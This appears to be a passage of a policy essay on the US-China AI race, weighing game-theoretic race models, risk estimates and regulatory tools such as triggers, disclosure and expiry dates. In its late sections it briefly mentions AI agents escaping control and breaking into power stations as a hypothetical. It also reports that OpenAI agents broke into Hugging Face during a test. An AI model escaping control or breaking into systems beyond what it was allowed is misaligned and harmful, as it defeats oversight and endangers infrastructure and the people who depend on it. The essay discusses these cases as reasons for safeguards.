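Whether one seventh is a high or a low bar depends on what "disaster" means. Many Americans would think Chinese dominance more than a seventh as bad as a serious accident from which countries recover, but far fewer would think it more than a seventh as bad as human extinction. People who invoke extinction to justify safety rules and then treat Chinese dominance as nearly as bad should explain why.

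*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists as one of the main assumptions of the race argument the belief that racing makes a country more secure. It traces this belief partly to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a clear imbalance of power prevents war because the stronger side gets its way without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. But a rival that expects AI to leave it permanently weaker might attack before that happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reasonably concludes that the effects of AI systems this powerful on international relations are very hard to predict.

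An American victory could also give a few people too much power, as Aguirre fears, so e should measure only how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Chinese officials can make the same calculation with the countries reversed. If both governments estimate that e is high, both will race, and each will accept more danger than it would if it trusted the other.

### Racing to the Precipice

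Game theorists have tried to work out how much danger rivals would accept. The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, builds the first AI.
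4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

The number e measures enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill affects who wins the race more than skimping on safety does.

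The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming that every team makes the best choice it can given what the others do.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

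Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the race is also safer when teams don't know who is ahead, because a team that knows a rival is just behind will cut safety to stay in front.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. A larger lead therefore allows more safety, which supports the case for combining safety rules with export controls that slow rivals.

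In the model, one country's restraint can also make the race more dangerous. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40 per cent. If the leader's government requires 0.8, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The second team therefore cuts its safety and wins, and the risk rises to just over 50 per cent. If both governments require 0.8, the second team cannot do this, the leader wins, and the risk falls to 20 per cent.

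One-sided restraint can therefore backfire in this model when it goes beyond what the lead can support. If enmity were lower, at e = 0.3, the leader could be completely safe and the second team would have no reason to overtake it. However, the model is very simple, because it treats safety as a single number and assumes that the race happens once and the winner takes everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that being first may not matter so much, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development might also be a race to stay ahead, with no finish line. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow, and losing it would matter much more.

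### When safety rules help the racers and when they hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how a safety rule affects everyone in the race. In its model, developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize. An unsafe developer saves the cost of precautions and works s times as fast as a safe one, but may suffer a setback that destroys all its winnings. The chance of a setback is p for a developer that always ignores safety. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

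When the prize is close and far larger than any earnings along the way, two conditions matter. If everyone ignores safety, the group progresses s times as fast but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the group when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

A single developer faces a different incentive, because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when the risk is higher still:

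p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these conditions create three zones.

| Chance of a setback for an unsafe developer | What is best for the developers as a group | What they do | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safety | Follow precautions | Little or none |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Ignore precautions | Helps |
| Below 33% | Speed | Ignore precautions | Hurts |

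With more than two developers, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because someone is more likely to cut corners and win. But if the prize is far away, developers may be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging some risk-taking can leave them better off.

Whether the bottom zone supports deregulation depends on who bears the harm. In the basic model, a setback harms only the developer responsible. Han and colleagues report that the results for a close prize do not change when all the racers share the damage, but a catastrophe could also kill people outside the race. Suppose each setback did outsiders harm worth nine times the winnings it destroyed. Speed would then be better overall only if s(1 − 10p) were greater than 1, which for s = 1.5 means a risk below about 3 per cent instead of 33.

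In the middle zone, a rule helps only if it binds everyone. A country that required only its own developers to behave safely would lose the race to an unsafe rival. Even a developer that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move does no better in a short race, because it may fall behind in one round.

### The desperate laggard

A country's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

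A simplified example shows why a state that is behind may gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway. If the harm from a disaster is 1 and the harm from defeat is e, the expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.6e from deploying. The state will deploy if e is more than 0.25, which means it considers defeat more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent and the chance of disaster were still 10 per cent, it would deploy only if e were more than about 0.67.

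The full model has a similar result. A laggard that is too weak, or that does not greatly fear defeat, waits, so the danger is lower while one state is clearly ahead and rises if the other catches up. But a capable laggard that strongly fears defeat cuts corners on safety, and the leader may take more risks to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete without cutting corners.

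China is probably a capable laggard, so the effect of a smaller American lead depends on how much China's leaders fear defeat. Some American restraint could make them less desperate if they think an American superintelligence would end their rule, but it could tempt them to race if they think they could live with second place. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe do not recommend helping a laggard catch up, and think reducing the enmity between rivals may be better. Their model assumes that both sides consider a shared disaster worse than defeat.

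Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people to play a race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

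The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Further analysis showed that if an opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a player would choose it next rose by more than 80 per cent. Players who were behind were also more likely to take risks than players who were ahead.

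These later findings are less reliable than results from the planned tests, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. A game between two volunteers also leaves out inspectors, voters and spies. But the findings suggest that a leader's caution may make its rival more cautious, a possibility the race argument usually leaves out. They also give Americans a reason to avoid falling behind, because the United States might then be as reckless as China would be in the same position.

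### Whether an agreement with China must come first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, restraint that backfires when only one team adopts it can work when both do. Niall Ferguson goes further. According to The Irish Times, he thinks the United States needs an agreement with China before it can control the "mafia-like" competition among its own companies.

Ferguson's claim is too strong when applied to modest rules. California, New York and the EU all passed laws on frontier models without waiting for China. His claim is much more plausible for a slowdown of a year or more, which would use up the American lead. But a domestic law could also come before an international agreement, the reverse of the order he proposes. The American government cannot credibly promise to limit its companies' training runs while it has no legal power to limit them or to find out what they are training. A domestic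 law that gave it those powers would make an agreement easier to reach.

Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators, a slower pace in democracies, and, as far as possible, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He doesn't insist on that order and accepts that some steps may be much harder than others. He also says that democracies can slow down without sacrificing the American lead. That is believable for a delay of a few months, especially with export controls, but a two-year delay would preserve the lead only if coordination with authoritarian governments succeeded.

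The history of biological weapons partly supports acting first, but it also shows the risk. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop such weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision helped produce a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States gave up little by acting first, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up a lead in AI could lose far more.

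Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that help rivals to cooperate. They wrote about companies, but the conditions apply to governments as well:

- The rivals trust each other.
- Both gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A side that cooperates loses little if the other cheats.
- A side that cheats gains little.
- Both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

The United States and China do badly on the first condition, though they do well on the last if superintelligence is as dangerous as many researchers fear. Inspections could help with the third and fourth, because a side that detected cheating early could resume development before it fell far behind. A short, renewable agreement would also limit what either side could gain by cheating.

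The leading country could also offer its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. It would be hard to win support for such a pact in Washington, where many people oppose giving China any AI technology. Still, the model suggests that a country should negotiate while it is ahead and has discoveries to share.

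### The September hotline

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This was a small step towards cooperation, not a major breakthrough. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Trump still accepted the race argument when he agreed to the channel. He said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

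On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected US-China talks to lead the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders were due to advance the talks when they met in Shenzhen later that month. Neither side committed to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. A week after Bessent spoke, it was still not public who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

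If a group of American AI agents escaped control and broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the American government had attacked it. A quick and believable warning over a hotline between the two governments could prevent retaliation. But American officials can warn China only about incidents that companies have reported, so the hotline would work much better if American law required companies to report serious incidents immediately.

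Sharing test methods could make both countries' models safer, but it could also increase the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a small improvement in safety can increase the total danger because a state may then deploy a powerful system it would otherwise have held back. This is less likely when enmity is high, since the rivals may be willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway. Test results could also reveal how close the rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that learns its rival is just behind takes fewer safety precautions, though one that learns it is far ahead can take more. The two governments can avoid most of this problem by sharing how they test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, without disclosing how well their best models perform.

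## Whether to regulate now or wait for better evidence

Governments negotiating with China and legislators at home both have to decide what to restrict before anyone knows which dangers are real. If they wait for better evidence, it may be much harder to act.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

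Waiting for better evidence can do harm, as it did with leaded petrol. In 1924, several American workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might reveal harm and asked for more research. The industry paid for most of that research. The United States began to phase out the additive only in the 1970s, after carmakers and refineries had relied on it for decades.

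Governments can also act too soon. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing illness.

Collingridge recommended keeping decisions flexible and limiting the harm from mistakes, so that people could correct them as they learned. He did not conclude that governments should always act early. His advice is good for most technologies, but it assumes that people survive the early mistakes.

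### Johnson's case for waiting

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued for waiting in two television interviews on 13 September 2026, while under pressure to cancel the House recess and pass a law on AI. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He said the AI companies had no consensus on guardrails and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to understand the technology. He accepted that some guardrails were necessary, but feared that the United States would lose its edge over China.

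Two weeks later, after the White House Accord, Johnson added an argument from experience. A House task force had spent most of 2024 on a framework for regulating AI, and a Senate group had published 31 pages of principles. According to his office's transcript, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he said much of that work had "now been rendered obsolete" because the leading laboratories were so far ahead. He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but offered no legislation, as Roll Call noted in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

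Johnson is right that a detailed law based on the models of 2024 might have aged badly. But his example also weakens the case for waiting. Congress studied AI for most of a year, and its conclusions were out of date within two years. If the technology keeps changing this fast, the findings of another year of study will also go out of date, and Congress will never understand AI well enough to act.

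Consensus among the companies is also a poor condition for legislation, because it would give each company a veto. Members of Congress lack expertise in designing aircraft and medicines too, and they leave the details of regulating them to agencies that have it. Winter and Bullock want governments to build that kind of expertise for AI.

### Whether extinction estimates can guide policy

The choice between acting and waiting is hardest when the risk is extinction, because nobody could learn from the event itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk.

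Forecasters usually justify a probability with past cases or a theory. Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for AI, because nothing similar has happened before and no theory predicts technical progress or how governments will respond to it. Forecasters must then rely on personal judgement, and people's judgements differ greatly.

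They consider a tournament held in 2022 the best attempt so far. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other kinds of events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

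Forecasters' track records cannot show whose estimates of such rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts except that he never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet a common scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

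A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends forecasts as a way to find out who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of progress can be useful. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts on extinction. But both groups predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off.

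Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. Their criticism of extinction risk estimates is convincing, but it does not fully support this recommendation. They also predict that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely, and as one reader replied below the essay, that prediction requires the kind of knowledge they say nobody has. The same reader suggested that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

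The law professor Matthew Tokson answered them a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments have long acted on risks they could not quantify precisely, including pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

Tokson also thinks the estimates of extinction risk have some basis. AI would cause extinction only if someone built AI that exceeded people in general ability, its goals conflicted with human interests, and humanity lost the conflict. Each step has a partial precedent. AI already beats people at chess, a system trained to sort data deleted the data because that was quickest, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results.

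This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result is still very uncertain. If each of the three probabilities could reasonably range from 10 to 90 per cent, their product could range from 0.1 to 73 per cent. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more. In the large 2023 survey mentioned earlier, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

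### How accurate an estimate needs to be

A very rough estimate of the risk of extinction may be enough to justify a cheap policy. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The table shows how high the risk would have to be for each of three policies to break even, given that loss and if the risk is spread evenly over the next 75 years. The costs and effects of the policies are invented.

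| Policy | Yearly cost | Share of the extinction risk it removes | Risk by 2100 at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $100 million | One hundredth | 0.02% |
| Strict testing | $20 billion | One tenth | 0.4% |
| A ban that always works | $2 trillion | All of it | 4.4% |

The reporting duties are worth their cost on the median risk estimate of either group in the tournament. Strict testing is easily worth its cost on the AI experts' median, but falls slightly short on the superforecasters'. The ban is not worth its cost on either median, though it is on the estimates of the quarter of AI experts who put the risk at 12 per cent or more. The case for an expensive policy therefore depends much more on risk estimates that nobody can defend.

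Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Their worry is fair when people count all the future generations that extinction would prevent. But the table includes only living Americans, and its lowest threshold, though small, is far from infinitesimal.

### Choosing the best worst case

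Tokson recommends "maximin", a rule that seems to avoid probabilities. A government compares the worst outcome each policy could lead to and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this favours regulation when a new technology creates a real risk of catastrophe.

Whether to regulate now or wait depends on which outcomes people consider. Someone who fears China may think the worst result of American restraint is that China recklessly builds a superintelligence that kills everyone. Someone who expects AI to bring large benefits may point to a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped.

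| Worst outcome without regulation | Worst outcome with regulation | What maximin recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Slower economic growth | Regulate |
| Extinction | Extinction, caused by a less careful rival | No answer |
| A cyberattack from which countries recover | Permanent rule by a hostile government | Do not regulate |
| An accident that kills thousands | Millions of deaths from diseases that AI would have cured | Do not regulate |

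Maximin also does not support most of the laws Tokson favours, such as California's SB 1047, which he praised as a small step in the right direction. A law that halves the chance of extinction still leaves extinction possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without it. Applied strictly, the rule would favour only a ban that was certain to work.

Tokson avoids some of these problems by considering only "nontrivial" risks and approving of regulation that reduces such a risk. This rule is more sensible, but it is no longer maximin. To apply it, a government has to make rough judgements of probability about which risks are large enough to count and how much a law would reduce them. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the uncertain harms.

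The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a more useful principle, that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who proposes a measure still has to show that it is cost-effective.

### What a year's wait is worth

Economists have studied what people could learn by waiting and what the wait would cost. Suppose a company can deploy a new AI system now or in a year. Deploying it now brings an extra benefit of 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system will cause an irreversible loss of L. If a year of study would reveal the danger, waiting gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × L. Waiting is therefore better when

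0.1 × L > 10,

which means when L is more than 100.

If only use can reveal the danger, waiting gains nothing. The company would face the same gamble a year later and would have lost 10. So it should deploy the system at once if the gamble is worth taking, or not at all. If a year of study instead has a one in four chance of revealing the danger, waiting is better only when L is more than 400. The value of a pause therefore depends on the research people do during it.

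*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) develops a fuller model, in which each sector of the economy decides when to adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

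In the model, a sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

µ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck).

Here µ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is disastrous, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with µ at 20 per cent, λ at 5 per cent a year and η at one half. With these values, a sector should adopt the new technology only if its gain this year is more than 0.5 per cent of the loss it risks. After 20 years without a disaster, µ falls to about 8 per cent and the threshold to about 0.2 per cent. Adoption starts in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows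 by 3.8 per cent.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. When growth is fast, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make this result depend on the damage being large. They also find that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

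The 40 or 60 years are not a reliable timetable for AI. The 20 per cent is twice a figure from a survey of AI experts, the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and the model leaves out rival countries that might adopt the technology first. It also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology.

### Harms that people discover only through use

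Joshua Gans, an economist who commented on Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, objects to that last assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology.

Suppose that an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 30 per cent chance of also causing damage of 50 a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of −5, so a cautious government might forbid it. But a year of use would reveal whether the system was harmful. There is a 70 per cent chance that it would prove harmless, in which case a second year would bring another 10. The expected value over both years is −5 + 7 = 2, so the trial is worthwhile.

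The calculation assumes that people can stop using the system if it proves harmful. If they cannot, the trial also carries a 30 per cent chance of a net loss of 40 in a second year. The expected value over the two years then falls to −10, so the trial is a mistake.

The table gives Gans's general results for "optimists", who would adopt the technology on current evidence, and "pessimists", who would not. Each entry compares a group's best choice with what it would do if it could learn nothing.

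| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, while mild pessimists may adopt a little in order to learn |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

Gans writes mainly about familiar harms, such as job losses and misinformation. Laboratory tests cannot show how a social media algorithm will affect the behaviour of millions of people, and for harms like these he makes a good case for early use, as long as the company can withdraw the product. A separate paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many situations, though the best approach depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits.

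The argument for learning by doing is much weaker for loss of control. A company can limit ordinary harm by first releasing a product to 1 per cent of its customers, but an AI system that escapes could do as much damage from a small trial as from a large one. OpenAI's agents, most of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Developers who want to learn by doing therefore need strong security even for the trial.

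### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

With frontier models, people learn both by waiting and by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In it, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse the scaling. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

An adaptive speed limit has been proved to give the regulator the best guarantee, whatever the company knows or wants. In each period, the regulator caps how far the technology may advance at the level it would choose, given its latest evidence, if it controlled the technology itself. The cap stops a reckless company from going further but still lets a company with private evidence of danger go more slowly.

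This guarantee holds under worst-case assumptions about the company's knowledge and motives. Unlike maximin in Tokson's sense, it still uses probabilities for the danger itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

The result supports the general idea behind Amodei's proposal to tie the pace of AI to evidence of safety. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced, and it includes only one company and no foreign rival. In practice, measuring progress and dealing with domestic and foreign competition are among the main difficulties with pacing.

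### When capabilities double every few months

The value of waiting also depends on how fast AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

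At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it, so it may first apply to models that can complete tasks ten times as long as the best models could when she signed. A study that takes a year may also describe models far less capable than those in use when it appears. Some findings will carry over to newer models, but the researchers will not know in advance which ones.

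Fast progress can also quickly change whether a precaution is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a year of study was worthwhile if the possible loss was more than 100. If the possible loss is 20 today and grows in proportion to the time horizon, it will pass 100 in a little over eight months. A regulator who was right to allow immediate release in January would then be wrong to allow it in October. This is only an illustration, because a model that can do a task five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous.

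Kolt and colleagues compare AI failures that spread to an epidemic, in which the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of early action only adds up. If infections double every three days, a government that waits ten days faces ten times as many cases, but each day of lockdown is roughly as burdensome whenever it happens. Late action may not work at all, so the case for intervening can get weaker even as the evidence gets better. The comparison fits a flaw in a model that thousands of connected companies use, but it applies much less well to a mistake confined to one hospital.

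However, fast progress also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner, as Johnson says. If the benefits of AI grow as quickly as its abilities, each month of delay also forgoes more of those benefits. Fast progress is therefore a good reason not to wait for settled evidence, but also a reason not to base permanent rules on today's evidence.

An early mistake matters less if legislators can easily correct it. Salib argues that Congress could later override state AI laws if they became inconsistent or badly written. A bad law is easier to reverse than a catastrophe, but a bad law can still last a long time. Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause.

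### Disclosure

Legislators can make early laws less risky by designing them to produce evidence and to be adjusted in response to it. Disclosure requirements are the least burdensome way to start, and people can support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

Waiting does not by itself produce evidence that the public can use. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

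Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, a reasonable concern. A law could instead require companies to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would still have to interpret it, and METR reports that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what much of the evidence meant.

### Triggers

A trigger is a duty that takes effect only when a model shows a specified ability. For example, a law could require ordinary reporting until a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and then require outside testing and government approval. Someone who thinks AI will never reach that point can accept the law, because they expect the stricter requirements never to apply.

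Triggers are a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators set a duty before any company has a profitable product to protect, but the duty applies only once there is evidence that it is needed. The computing thresholds in the European and American laws are crude triggers, but they measure how much computation went into training a model, not what it can do.

A trigger has to allow for progress between tests. If evaluators test models every six months and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon will roughly triple between tests. Legislators who think a certain time horizon is dangerous should therefore set the trigger at about a third of that level, or require more frequent tests.

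Triggers fail if evaluators miss an ability or the danger comes from one nobody thought to list. Kolt and colleagues note that existing frameworks rarely specify what evidence would change the rules. For instance, the EU can add new uses of AI to its high-risk list, but it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. They think this flexibility may be better than precise rules that try to anticipate everything. They also want regulators to act on early test results when the danger looks serious, without waiting for a full study.

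When officials have discretion, companies can lobby them to do nothing. A sensible law would probably have automatic triggers for known dangers and an emergency power for surprises. It should also allow its limits to be loosened. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the regulator adjusts its limit on a new technology as it becomes more or less optimistic about the technology's safety.

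### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Under it, sectors where a disaster would do little damage may adopt the new technology freely, while the most dangerous sectors must wait until a fixed date. They prove that, in their model, some policy of this kind is better than no regulation.

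A fixed expiry date for a law makes sense when time alone brings evidence. With AI, researchers might have learned little by that date, and companies could then release a dangerous system only because the law had expired.

Expiry dates have not reliably made Congress reconsider the evidence either. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In both cases, the outcome depended heavily on the balance of votes in Congress.

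Legislators could improve on this by requiring an independent review before the date and by choosing carefully what happens if they fail to agree. Reporting duties that have produced nothing useful could lapse automatically. A limit on a dangerous kind of system could stay in force until a regulator found enough evidence to lift it, although it would then work like a conditional ban. The choice matters a great deal in a Congress as divided as that of 2026, which would most likely let any deadline pass without a vote.
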